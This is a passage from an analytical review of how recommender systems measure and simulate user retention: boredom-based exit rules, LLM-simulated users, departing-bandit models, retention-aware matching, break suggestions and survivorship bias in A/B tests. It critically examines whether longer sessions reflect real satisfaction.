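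satisfaction = (1 − w) · (½ · e^(−g/T) + ½ · d)

Here w is 1 if the user follows up with a reworded query and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if she searches again the next day. The gap g is the time until her next search, divided by a typical gap from her own history. This division matters because, as the researchers acknowledge, active users have short gaps anyway. T controls how quickly the score falls as g grows.

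Treating a reworded query as a failure is sensible, since it usually means the results were poor. The rest of the formula is harder to defend for search. Zhou and colleagues write that searchers often stop quickly once they are satisfied. But if the man with the dripping tap finds his repair video on the first attempt and doesn't search again for a month, his score is close to 0, about the same as if he had needed to reword his query.

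The researchers set both weights to ½ because the resulting score correlated best with the gap term and next-day return combined. This compares the score only with its own components. Comparing it with users' survey answers would have tested whether it measures satisfaction. In a two-month live test, reworded queries fell by 0.319%, watch time rose by 0.611%, and more people searched again the next day. The fall in reworded queries is the best sign that people were better served, though some may have given up on their search instead.

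Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Inaccessible Boundary*, likewise write that retention reflects "overall satisfaction". They predict whether lapsed users will keep returning after an advertisement brings them back, so that Kuaishou can decide how much to bid for the advertisement. Kuaishou can use the prediction for this without knowing why people return.

One test by Ma and colleagues bears on how much the videos affect whether users return. Their model predicted return over the next day with an AUC of 0.730 using only a user's profile and earlier behavior. Adding data on what the person watched after coming back raised the AUC to 0.747. Ma and colleagues call this a substantial gain, but most of the model's predictive power came from information available before that viewing began. This would fit with return depending heavily on established routines, although it could also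 mean that viewing records are a poor guide to whether people enjoyed themselves.

Retention can also rise when the recommender isn't rewarded for it. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop Kuaishou's recommender from narrowing people's interests. The method continuously inserts a few randomly chosen videos into users' feeds and trains part of the recommender on the responses. In a live test, daily active users rose by 0.069% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.029%, both statistically significant. The number of videos that people played to the end also rose significantly, by 0.277%, but total watch time didn't.

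*SWIM* (2026) describes a method for choosing among complete lists of videos. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed, the method raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%).

Tests this short probably miss most of the effect on return. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, a one-week test captures about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%. The small gains reported for GFN4Retention's successors could therefore grow considerably, but two weeks is too short to learn whether people who start coming back more often are still glad of it months later.

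## Simulated users who end a session from boredom or fatigue

RecSim's users leave when a time budget runs out, and KuaiSim's leave when they lose patience. In other simulators, users leave when the items are too alike or a category repeats too soon. Some simulators use a language model to play the user and decide after each page whether to open the next.

Rules based on boredom or fatigue seem closer to what people do, but they give a recommender new ways to prolong a visit, sometimes without showing people anything they like better. One can check for this by comparing session length with the average reward per item, such as how often the user clicks or how much of each video she watches. If sessions get longer while the average stays flat or falls, the recommender is keeping users longer without showing them better items.

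### Variety as a reason to stay

Zou and colleagues reward a recommender with a constant divided by the return time. They first tested their method, FeedRec, on 1,000 simulated users and 5,000 simulated items. Each user and item has ten weights, one per topic, with most of the weight on a main topic. The probability that a user clicks an item is the cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 if they have the same mix of topics and close to 0 if they have little in common.

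Staying and returning depend on the variety D of the items shown so far. To calculate D, the program takes every pair of items m and n and averages

Σ θₘ · log(θₘ / θₙ)

where θₘ and θₙ are the weights of a topic in the two items, and the sum runs over the ten topics. D is 0 if all items have the same mix and grows as they differ. In the linear version, more variety is always better:

chance of staying = a · D + b

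return time = V − d · D

Here a, b, d and V are constants, and a, d and V are positive. The other version has a best level of variety, μ, and a constant σ that sets how quickly users lose interest on either side of it:

chance of staying = e^(−(D − μ)² / σ)

return time = V · (1 − e^(−(D − μ)² / σ))

Zou and colleagues call this version quadratic, although the curve is bell-shaped. If D equals μ exactly, the chance of staying is 1 and the return time is 0. A user whose recommender keeps D at μ therefore never leaves, so anyone who reuses the formula should add a maximum session length.

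FeedRec had to learn the best level of variety from the simulated users' behavior. In the linear version, its lists became more varied during training, and users browsed further and returned sooner. In the version with a moderate optimum, its lists settled at medium variety. The researchers had built the users' preference for variety into the simulation, so they knew the right answer in advance. This makes it a fair test of the learning method, but it can't show that real people like variety.

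Neither formula for staying includes the user's own interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user likes only cooking. A recommender that shows her nothing else might get a click on 90% of items and an 80% chance that she stays after each one, so she sees 5 items on average and clicks 4.5 of them. A recommender that mixes all ten topics might get clicks on only 40% of items but a 95% chance of staying, which gives 20 items and 8 clicks. The mixed recommender scores better on browsing depth, return time and even total clicks, although most of what it shows doesn't interest her. She would stay almost as long if it left out cooking altogether.

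Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had verified the link between variety and engagement. They looked for it in 17 days of logs from the online retailer JD.com, where they trained versions of FeedRec on different rewards and estimated the results by reweighting logged sessions:

| Reward used in training | Products browsed per session | Clicks per session | Clicks per 100 products | Return time (days) |
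|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 18.1 | 2.62 | 14.5 | 6.96 |
| Browsing depth | 21.8 | 2.82 | 12.9 | 4.88 |
| Return time | 23.5 | 3.72 | 15.9 | 3.93 |
| All three | 25.6 | 4.03 | 15.8 | 3.90 |

Compared with rewarding clicks, rewarding depth made sessions 20% longer but lowered the click rate by 11%. Rewarding return time raised both session length and click rate. So in these estimates, a recommender that aims only for long sessions gets them partly by showing people more products they ignore.

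FeedRec also favored more varied products than the other methods did, and the researchers conclude that "enhancing diversity is also a means of improving user satisfaction". The logs don't establish this, because a shopper with broad interests may both browse longer and get more varied recommendations without the variety causing the longer browsing.

### The origin of the boredom rule

Simulators that end a session over repetition mostly follow *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a mechanism called "feel bored then quit". The mechanism is based on a week of data from 7,176 Kuaishou users. They were very heavy users, viewing 34.2 million videos in total, or about 680 per person per day. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags.

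The researchers used the share of a video that users watched and the time they spent in its comments as indicators of satisfaction. Both were lower when a user had watched many videos with the same tag within an hour, and when little time had passed since the last such video.

Repetition may not be the reason people watch a smaller share of each video. People who swipe quickly see more videos with the same tag in an hour and watch less of each one, whether or not the repeats bore them. Someone who sees 50 such videos in an hour, for example, can spend at most 72 seconds on each on average. Fast swipers also have shorter gaps between similar videos.

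The indicators also describe how people watch, while the rule is about when they leave. In KuaiEnv, the simulator that Gao and colleagues built from Kuaishou data, the program counts how many of the last N videos share a tag with the new one. If the count is more than a set number n, the session ends. A gradual decline in watching has become a certain exit. (The paper gives N = 1 and n = 1 for the main experiment. Taken literally, these settings can never end a session, because one video can't provide more than one match. The code presumably uses "at least".)

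Gao and colleagues do have a more gradual model of boredom, which they use for training:

satisfaction = interest / (1 + overexposure)

Overexposure is a sum over the similar items a user has already seen, with older items counting less. When overexposure is 1, satisfaction is half of what the user's interest alone would give. Sensitivity to repetition is also estimated for each user, and the estimates are higher for active users. But the recommenders' final scores come from the environment with the abrupt exit.

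They added a similar rule to VirtualTaobao, a simulator of online shoppers in which 27 numbers between 0 and 1 describe each product. A shopper quits if the new product lies within a distance of 3.0 of any of the last five. If the numbers are spread evenly, two random products are only about 2.1 apart, so almost any two unrelated products would end the session. A designer copying this rule would need to check first how far apart products usually are.

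In KuaiEnv, UCB, a simple method that increasingly repeats whatever has worked, had the highest satisfaction per video but the shortest sessions. The researchers' own method learned to avoid repeats and reached the maximum session length of 100 videos. They accurately describe the goal as a trade-off between satisfaction per video and session length, but the exit rule determines how much satisfaction per video a recommender should give up for a longer session.

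Researchers could test the rule on real exits using KuaiRand, where some of the randomly inserted videos repeat the category of the previous video. If repetition drives people away, users should leave more often after these repeats than after the other inserted videos.

### LERL's version of the rule

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses a milder penalty. In its method, LERL, a language model (Llama-3-8B) uses written reflections on earlier users' sessions to pick categories that the current user has not seen too much of lately. A reinforcement learning policy then chooses six videos from those categories. The researchers ran LERL in KuaiSim but replaced the usual reason for leaving.

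Each user starts with an allowance of 20 requests and loses one extra request whenever two lists in a row contain videos from the same category. If this happens every time, the first list uses one request and every later list uses two, so the session ends after 11 lists. If it never happens, the session lasts 20 lists. The published results fit this reading, since one method averaged 11.000 lists on one of the datasets, with no variation between runs.

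As described, LERL's rule doesn't depend on clicks, so a user who ignores every video still makes all 20 requests if the categories keep changing. In Si and Wei's version of KuaiSim, by contrast, a user loses patience faster if she responds to nothing on a list. LERL's rule also compares only consecutive lists, so a recommender could alternate six cooking videos with six football videos for the whole session without penalty. This kind of boredom ends with the session, unlike fatigue that lowers visits over weeks.

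Xia and colleagues cite two sources for the rule, Gao and colleagues and *Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* by Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023). The second is about video length rather than repetition. On the Chinese app WeChat's video service, the last video before a user left tended to be longer than other videos, which Quan and colleagues take as a sign that long videos tire people.

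A simpler explanation is that long videos are more likely to be playing when an outside event ends the session. If a tram reaches someone's stop at a random moment, a 60-second video is six times as likely to be playing as a 10-second one, provided people watch both to the end. Long videos would then be common among last videos even if they tired nobody. Quan and colleagues' data make this plausible, because average viewing time rose almost in proportion to video length.

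On both datasets, LERL had the longest sessions and the highest total reward, which came from simulated clicks. The table compares it with TD3 and DNaIR, which also rewards variety.

| Dataset | Method | Lists per session | Reward per list | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | TD3 | 11.7 | 0.581 | 6.7 |
| KuaiRand | DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.720 | 9.8 |
| KuaiRand | LERL | 17.2 | 0.719 | 12.3 |
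| KuaiRec | TD3 | 11.0 | 0.800 | 8.8 |
| KuaiRec | DNaIR | 13.1 | 0.710 | 9.2 |
| KuaiRec | LERL | 16.4 | 0.637 | 10.5 |

On KuaiRand, LERL's lead over DNaIR comes entirely from longer sessions, because the reward per list is practically the same. On KuaiRec, LERL ranks fifth of nine methods in reward per list. Its sessions are 49% longer than TD3's, but its reward per list is 20% lower. Xia and colleagues treat total reward as a measure of overall satisfaction and conclude that LERL increases long-term satisfaction. But the KuaiRec results could equally mean that users saw many more lists that suited them less.

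The design of the comparison also favors LERL. Its language model has instructions to avoid overexposed categories, which the simulator penalizes, while most of the other methods have to discover the penalty by trial and error. Sessions became much shorter when the part that plans categories was removed. This shows that the planner avoids the penalty well, but not that real people would stay longer.

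### Longer sessions with lower rewards

The same pattern appears in other environments that use the boredom rule. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) describes DORL, a method that steers a recommender away from the most popular categories. In its main test, a session ends if a new video shares a category with any of the last four, or after 30 videos. A recommender could reach the 30-video limit by rotating through five categories in a fixed order, as long as it never shows the same video twice.

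On KuaiRec, where the reward is viewing time divided by video length, DORL's sessions averaged 26.7 videos, compared with 12.8 for MOPO, an older method. Simulated users watched more of each video with MOPO, which had an average reward of 0.892 per video, compared with 0.767 for DORL. DORL still had the higher total reward per session, at 20.5 compared with 11.4. The differences were much smaller on KuaiRand, where DORL's sessions had 10% more videos and a 2% lower reward per video.

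*EasyRL4Rec* (2024), which presents a software library of such environments, compares twelve methods on MovieLens, using another model to predict how each user would rate each film. One method showed users an average of 7.6 films with an average predicted rating of 3.87, while DORL showed 17.3 films with an average of 2.64. DORL's total rating was the highest of the twelve, at 45.8 against the other method's 29.5, although its films had the third-lowest average rating. Ratings are never negative, so even a film the user would give one star adds 1 to the total. Any recommender that delays the exit will therefore gain, even if it shows films the user would dislike.

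The library also has a mode that switches off the exit rule and gives every session the same number of rounds. A recommender can then raise its total reward only by showing items with higher rewards. Researchers who want to claim that their method satisfies users better could report this score beside the usual one.

The most direct test of whether variety alone can prolong a session comes from *Beyond Temporal Proximity*. The researchers used a language model's explanations of why simulated sessions ended to derive a filter that blocks videos with recently shown tags. They added different versions of it to the same reinforcement learning method and ran them in an environment built from KuaiRand, where the reward is based on clicks and a session has at most 30 videos:

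| Filter | Videos per session | Reward per video | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 0.467 | 3.8 |
| Blocks tags of the last five videos | 12.3 | 0.546 | 6.7 |
| Blocks every tag already shown | 30 | 0.442 | 13.2 |
| Follows the simulator's actual exit rule | 30 | 0.522 | 15.7 |

The filter has no information about the user's tastes. Blocking every tag already shown made sessions 3.7 times as long and lowered the reward per video by 5%. The researchers attribute the higher total reward to longer interaction rather than better recommendations.

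The last row also shows that a policy can keep sessions long while recommending better videos. The filter based on the actual exit rule blocks fewer videos, so the policy has more good ones to choose from. Its reward per video was 12% above that of the unfiltered policy. Sessions lasted 30 videos in both of the last two rows, so session length doesn't show which recommender suited users better.

### Users played by language models

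A language model can decide for itself when a simulated user has had enough. In Agent4Rec and SimUSER, researchers write a description of a person into the model's instructions, including her tastes and how active she is. The model then sees recommendations one page at a time, picks items, and decides whether to continue or exit. (Language models can also have a smaller role: Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, use one to analyze the items and a separate logical model to imitate engagement.)

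A simulated user's tastes should determine what she picks, and her activity trait should determine only how long she browses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, tested whether the two stay separate. They had GPT-4o-mini play users of both simulators, with data from MovieLens and from Amazon reviews of CDs. A standard recommender, SASRec, supplied 20 items for each user, which the researchers split into five pages of four. Some items came from the top of SASRec's ranking and the rest from the bottom, with the best shown first.

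The researchers took users with low activity, changed the trait to high and left everything else as it was. They recorded how many pages each user viewed and the satisfaction score that the simulator gave. They then repeated the test with fewer good items. These are the results for films:

| Simulated users | Pages viewed, half the films good | Satisfaction | Pages viewed, a tenth good | Satisfaction |
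|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec, low activity | 1.00 | 3.18 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| Agent4Rec, high activity | 3.10 | 7.44 | 3.89 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER, low activity | 4.44 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| SimUSER, high activity | 4.97 | 7.12 | 4.99 | 6.03 |

Agent4Rec's low-activity users left after one page whether the list was good or bad. Its high-activity users viewed more pages when the list was worse, except with CDs, where they viewed slightly fewer. SimUSER's high-activity users viewed nearly all five pages in every condition. Only SimUSER's low-activity users clearly left sooner when the films were worse. So for three of the four groups, a recommender could do little to lengthen a session by showing better films, although a researcher could lengthen it by changing a word in the instructions.

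Satisfaction rose with activity too. Agent4Rec's active users scored a list with two good films out of twenty at 6.51, while its inactive users scored a list with ten good films at 3.18. When the researchers strengthened traits that describe taste, such as a liking for variety, page counts and satisfaction changed much less. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the assigned activity rather than the quality of the recommendations.

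If activity stays fixed, the worse list gets the lower score in every row of the table, so researchers who test two recommenders on the same simulated users can still detect a difference in quality. The scores become misleading when the groups of simulated users differ in activity, or when a researcher takes a high score as a sign that users would be satisfied.

Kim and colleagues also found that active simulated users picked items further from their stated tastes, even on the same page. They argue that real people behave differently, because more active users in both datasets gave lower ratings on average. The rank correlation between activity and average rating was −0.37 for films and −0.07 for CDs.

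These correlations don't show that active people are choosier, because someone who has seen 500 films has probably run out of obvious favorites and moved on to weaker ones, which would lower her average rating. In that case the simulated users are realistic in picking more mediocre films, but not in reporting more satisfaction afterwards.

Habit can keep people doing something they no longer enjoy, as with the cinema visitors who went on eating stale popcorn. A simulated user who keeps paging through poor recommendations could reasonably model such a person, provided her satisfaction falls. In Agent4Rec and SimUSER, however, longer browsing comes with higher satisfaction, so a habitual user would appear very satisfied.

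### A quality standard for each page

Kim and colleagues address this by giving each simulated user a page-level quality anchor, a standard for judging a page. To set the anchor, they take the user's five most frequent categories and calculate how many appear, on average, in each item from her past sessions, giving recent sessions more weight. They then calculate the average for the current page and divide it by the anchor to label the page.

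Suppose a woman's past films matched 1.5 of her favorite genres on average. A page of four films that match 2, 1, 1 and 0 of these genres averages 1.0, so the ratio of the page's average to her past average is 0.67. For films, a page with a ratio below 0.7 is labeled "below", as this one is. A page with a ratio of around 1 or more is labeled "above", and pages in between are "normal". For CDs, the researchers lowered the two thresholds to 0.3 and 0.5.

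The label limits what the activity trait can do:

- After an "above" page, the user always views at least one more.
- The first "normal" page also leads to one more page. After later ones, activity and accumulated fatigue influence the decision.
- A "below" page at the very start gets one more chance, but two in a row force the user to leave, however active she is.

With these rules, Agent4Rec's inactive users stayed longer when the pages were good, and active users in both simulators left earlier once the pages became poor. The satisfaction scores of active users also rose less. Exits improved largely because the researchers' instructions tell the model when it must stay or leave.

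They also added the simulated choices to SASRec's training data and tested the model on real choices. For Agent4Rec's low-activity users on MovieLens, the film a person actually chose was among the top five recommendations 40.8% of the time with the anchor, up from 39.2% without it. For SimUSER's low-activity users, the anchor lowered that share from 40.3% to 39.3%, although most other combinations improved. This tests whether the simulated users pick plausible films, but provides little evidence about when real people would stop browsing.

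GPT-4o also rated, on a five-point scale, how human the sessions seemed. With the anchor, Agent4Rec's score for films rose from 3.57 to 4.15 and SimUSER's from 4.26 to 4.35. GPT-4o may be wrong about how people browse in the same ways as the model simulating them, so a comparison with real users' exits would be much stronger evidence.

A recommender can also prolong sessions without improving its recommendations, because the anchor measures genres rather than quality. A page of badly made thrillers counts as "above" for a thriller fan, so she must view another page. The rule also delays the exit of a user who found what she wanted on the first page. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that leaving at that point can be reasonable and describe the rule as a delay of one page, but a recommender that keeps matching her favorite genres can repeat the delay until the list runs out.

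A recommender trained with this anchor would learn nearly the opposite of one trained with the boredom rule. If the recommender keeps showing a user only her favorite categories, she continues browsing under the anchor, leaves under KuaiEnv's rule, and has a shorter visit under LERL's. Designers could test which better matches user behavior on a particular platform by randomly varying how often categories repeat and recording when people leave.

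## Models in which users leave for good

In the simulators described so far, leaving is temporary or ends the simulation. KuaiSim, for instance, brings every user back within ten days. For a recommender to learn that a mistake may make a user leave for good, the model must include permanent departure and make its probability depend on what the recommender shows.

### Departing bandits

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, dividing her plays between trying unfamiliar machines and using the best one so far. Her choices usually don't affect how long she can play, but they do in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). In this version, the machines are categories of content, and a payout is a click. Users arrive one after another. A user who clicks always stays for another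 recommendation, while one who doesn't click may leave and never return.

Suppose all users are alike. They click on a category with probability P, and after not clicking they leave with probability Λ. Each recommendation therefore loses the user with probability Λ · (1 − P), so she sees 1 / (Λ · (1 − P)) recommendations on average and clicks on a share P of them:

expected clicks = P / (Λ · (1 − P))

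With invented numbers for two categories:

| Category | Click probability | Chance of leaving after no click | Recommendations before leaving | Clicks before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 60% | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| Cooking | 40% | 10% | 16.7 | 6.7 |

Gossip has the better immediate click rate, but a recommender that always shows cooking gets more than twice as many clicks in total. People who don't want a cooking video usually wait for the next one, while half of those who don't want gossip leave for good.

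The formula doesn't distinguish patience from habit. Suppose a student swipes through clips whenever she waits for a lift. If she clicks on only 20% of them but leaves after 2% of those she ignores, she provides an average of 12.5 clicks, more than either category in the table. Users in this model also never leave because of a click, so clickbait carries no risk of losing them, even if they regret every click.

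Users who differ make the problem harder. In Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, the recommender knows what each type of user likes and how common each type is, but not which type it is serving. The first dislike ends the session. The platform can't recognize returning users, so the model treats the end of a session as the loss of a user. In their example, half of the users belong to each type:

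| | Type A likes it | Type B likes it | First recommendation liked | Average likes before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 9.6 |
| Category 2 | 79% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 |

A recommender that looks only one step ahead always shows category 2, but the best policy is to always show category 1. A user who likes 95% of what she sees gives 19 likes on average before her first dislike, while one who likes about 80% gives only about four. The likes from type A users who stay more than make up for those lost when type B users leave. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that there is no limit to how much worse the shortsighted policy can be in examples like this.

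"Social welfare" here means the average number of likes, but the two types of user fare very differently. A type B user enjoys about 4.3 items on average if she is shown category 2 but only 0.1 if she is shown category 1, which makes nine out of ten type B users leave after the first recommendation. A recommender that maximizes the overall average drives away nearly half of its users because it can keep the others for longer.

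The recommender can't easily avoid this by finding out the user's type first. Both types like category 2 about equally, so it learns almost nothing from a like there. A dislike of category 1 would show that the user is type B, but by then the user has left. If users gave the recommender a second chance, it could try category 1 once and switch after a dislike. Ben-Porat and colleagues allow second chances in their general model, but their solution for two types assumes that users leave the first time they don't click.

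For two user types and two categories, they show that the best policy either stays with one category or switches once. In their example, the best policy switches after seven clicks, but this yields only about one more click per 82,000 users than never switching, because few users stay long enough to see the second category.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also give a method for learning a good policy when the probabilities are unknown. It applies one candidate policy to each user from arrival to departure, favoring policies that might still turn out best. The total number of clicks lost while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the loss per user falls to about a tenth. These mathematical guarantees apply to users who behave as the model assumes, and neither work tests whether real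 people leave this way.

### Retention on matching platforms

On a dating or recruiting platform, the recommender shows people to one another. Popular users can receive far more matches than they need while others get none and leave. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks people by how much a match would raise the chance that both sides stay.

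The retention function f(x, m), learned from profiles and past behavior, is the probability that user x stays after receiving m matches. In data from a large Japanese dating platform, people with few matches in February 2025 were much less likely to log in again in March, and the first few matches made the largest difference. In the researchers' synthetic data, the probability of staying reaches 95% at a "satisfactory match count" that differs between users, then rises only slowly.

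Here is how the rule works for a single recommendation, with invented numbers. Suppose people stay with a probability of 50% if they have no matches, 70% with one and 80% with two, and that nothing changes beyond ten. The visitor has one match, so a second would raise her probability of staying by 10 percentage points. A candidate with a 60% chance of matching her is therefore worth 6 points to her:

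| Candidate | Matches so far | Chance of a match | Visitor's gain | Candidate's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 10 | 60% | 6 points | 0 points | 6 points |
| Overlooked | 0 | 30% | 3 points | 6 points | 9 points |

A system that maximizes matches shows the popular candidate, while the researchers' method, MRet, shows the overlooked one, even though a match with that candidate is half as likely.

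Finding the best list of several candidates takes too much computation, so MRet gives each candidate y a separate score for visitor x and sorts by it:

score = f(x, mₓ + A · r) / A + f(y, m_y + r) − f(y, m_y)

Here r is the chance of a match, mₓ and m_y are the numbers of matches the two people already have, and A is the total visibility of all positions on the list, with the top one counting as 1. If each further match helps no more than the one before, this sorting maximizes a lower bound on the true gain. The researchers checked the shortcut against every possible list on a platform with 20 users on each side, and the results were almost identical.

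In simulations with 1,000 artificial users on each side, MRet kept more users than the alternatives, while producing about 70% as many matches as the match-maximizing system. That system kept hardly more users than random lists. A fairness method called FairCo, which gives people exposure in proportion to how likely others are to match with them, also kept fewer users than MRet. It did not account for how many matches each person needed, so some had more than enough while others had too few.

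The researchers then built a simulation from the dating platform's data, with retention curves estimated from 60,000 records. Matches were much rarer there. MRet kept the most users, maximizing matches came second, and random lists and FairCo kept far fewer. The same curves determined which simulated users left, so the simulation assumes that matches cause people to stay. But someone who logs in every evening has more chances to match and is also more likely to log in next month, even if her matches make no difference.

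A good match can also be a reason to leave, because a person who finds a partner no longer needs the service. The retention function takes the number of matches as input but not how they turn out, and MRet's assumption about the function allows it to fall as matches increase. If it fell after the third match because many people had found someone by then, MRet would start ranking the visitor's most promising candidates lower.

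In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a simpler version of the idea on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform where recruiters send candidates messages called scouts. The existing system ranked candidates by the chance of a match. The new one raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts, if a match was reasonably likely. The increase was smaller for candidates who already appeared near the top of many lists.

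About 3,000 recruiters used each system for four weeks in late 2025. The researchers counted a candidate as lost if she had been active in the four weeks before the test but didn't log in during it. The odds of losing a candidate were 4.3% lower with the new system, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). If 30% of candidates would otherwise have left, a reduction of that size would lower the share to 29.1%. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10% lower odds to 1% higher.

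The test was probably less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers randomized recruiters, not candidates, and about 14,000 candidates appeared on the lists of both groups. Each of these candidates counts in both groups with the same outcome, which pulls the estimate toward zero. Among candidates who appeared on only one group's lists, the odds were 5.2% lower, but this sample was smaller and the result even less certain. The researchers also found no sign that more companies left.

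As on the dating platform, the measure does not distinguish success from failure. A candidate who stops logging in because she has a new job counts as lost. Even if this kind of churn clearly fell, one would therefore need a second figure, such as the number of people hired, to call it an improvement for candidates.

### Breaks and recovering interest

A user can also leave because she has had too much of something she likes. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with the user's visits as the predators and her interest as the prey. Frequent visits deplete her interest, so she visits less, which lets her interest recover.

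Let λ be how often she visits and z her interest, from 0 to 1. The platform replaces a share p of its recommendations with a suggestion to take a break. Then

dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which visits and interest change. In the first equation, visits decline at rate α if nothing sustains them, and good recommendations increase them by an amount that depends on their quality β and on the user's interest. In the second, interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and δ determines how much of it each recommendation uses up. Breaks weaken both effects of recommendations.

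Visits and interest swing up and down and gradually settle. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels where they come to rest:

z = α / (β(1 − p))

λ = (βγ / (αδ)) · z(1 − z)

The product z(1 − z) explains why a pause can lead to more visits. It is largest when z is one half. Interest that is nearly used up has little left to regrow from, and interest that is nearly full has little room to grow. Without breaks, interest settles at α/β. If that is below one half, the user is visiting too heavily for her interest to regrow quickly, and breaks can bring it up to one half. The best share of breaks is then

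p = 1 − 2α/β

If α/β is already one half or more, the best share is zero.

In their experiments, Saig and Rosenfeld set α to 0.065, γ to 0.02 and δ to 0.001, and β to the square of the user's star rating divided by 100. The table gives the long-run result under these constants for a user who rates every item the same. The last column counts only the part of her visits filled with content instead of break prompts.

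| Rating | Best share of breaks | Visits without breaks | Visits with breaks | Visits' worth of content with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 48% | 14.8 | 19.2 | 10.0 |
| 4 stars | 19% | 11.9 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 stars | 0% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 stars | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The users who like the recommendations most should get the most breaks, because they would otherwise use up their interest fastest. Users who rate everything two stars leave for good, with or without breaks. Too many breaks can also drive away a satisfied user. If the platform replaces more than 59% of recommendations with breaks, the visits of a user who rates everything four stars fall to zero.

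In this model, breaks make people visit more often but see less content overall. The five-star user visits 30% more often and sees about a third less content. Saig and Rosenfeld define engagement as the number of interactions, and their simulation counts break suggestions as interactions. Breaks would be a clear success for a platform that measures return time, but might be a loss for one that sells advertisements between videos.

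To choose a share of breaks for each user, the platform first tries a few shares on small groups (5%, 10% and 15% in the main experiment). It then predicts how often each user would visit under each share, fits the model's curve to those predictions and picks the share at the curve's peak.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested this on simulated users built from the MovieLens film ratings. Their method raised the visit rate by 5.98% compared with never suggesting breaks. A simple rule that imposed a break whenever visits became too frequent raised it by 5.74%, but only with the best threshold, which the researchers picked afterwards. A slightly lower threshold led to a lower visit rate than having no breaks. A test on ratings of comic books gave similar results.

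The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the same equations, so these gains show that the method can find good break rates if people tire in this way. The researchers also simulated users whose visits depended only on how good the items were. Breaks could only do harm for them, and the method correctly suggested none. This is some evidence that the method avoids needless breaks, but not that real interest runs down and recovers as the equations describe.

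The model also counts a visit made on impulse the same as one made with a plan to watch something, though other models try to distinguish them. At the best setting, about half of what the five-star user gets is a suggestion to stop, yet she opens the app more often. She might be enjoying a healthier rhythm or repeatedly checking for something worth watching.

Saig and Rosenfeld believe breaks can help people, but caution that optimizing them won't necessarily improve well-being. A platform could time breaks so that rewards arrive irregularly, exploiting psychological weaknesses to "foster" addictive habits. They recommend that platforms suggest breaks openly and measure whether the breaks help.

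### The users who remain

When users can leave for good, the users a platform measures are not a representative sample of those who tried it. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, only 52.5% of users like the first recommendation from category 1. Among those who remain each time, 87% like the second and 94% like the third. The percentage rises because most of the people who disliked the recommendations have left, not because the recommendations have improved.

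Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, examines what this does to A/B tests. In Ma's model, new users arrive every period and fall into two groups that the platform can tell apart. Each user leaves for good with probability

(1 − q) · (1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations for her group, such as the share of items she clicks. The number e stands for everything the platform can't see, such as her job or personality. It is ¾ for half of the people in each group and ¼ for the rest. A strong habit would also fit here, since it would keep someone on the platform even when the recommendations are poor.

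Suppose 500 people from each group join every month. The old recommender gives the first group a quality of 75% and the second 25%, so the average newcomer gets 50%. But the second group leaves three times as fast, so after a few years the platform has about 5,330 users from the first group and 1,780 from the second. The platform's statistics on these users show an average quality of 62.5%, which is higher than the 50% the average newcomer gets.

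Now a developer tests a new recommender that is slightly worse for the first group and much better for the second. The qualities are those of Ma's simulation, and the rest of the table follows from the model:

| | First group | Second group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, old recommender | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Monthly churn, old recommender | 9.4% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Users, old recommender | 5,330 | 1,780 | 7,110 |
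| Quality, new recommender | 70.3% | 43.8% | 63.7% in the test, 61.1% in the long run |
| Monthly churn, new recommender | 11.1% | 21.1% | 13.6% in the test, 14.6% in the long run |
| Users in the long run, new recommender | 4,490 | 2,370 | 6,860 |

In a one-month test, average quality rises and churn falls, so the developer launches the new recommender. The number of users grows for two months and stays above its old level for several more. In the end, the platform has 250 fewer users than before the launch, and lower average quality.

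The test's result is correct for the users on the platform at that moment, but it is misleading about the future because the mix of users then changes. The second group's churn falls quickly, which produces an early gain. The first group's losses are small each month, but they keep adding up because these users used to stay for a long time.

The new recommender does worse on Ma's two measures, the number of users and the average quality they get, but the average newcomer now gets a quality of 57% instead of 50%. Average quality falls partly because members of the second group stay longer and so make up 35% of users instead of 25%. Judging a platform by the average over current users therefore penalizes it for keeping people it used to drive away.

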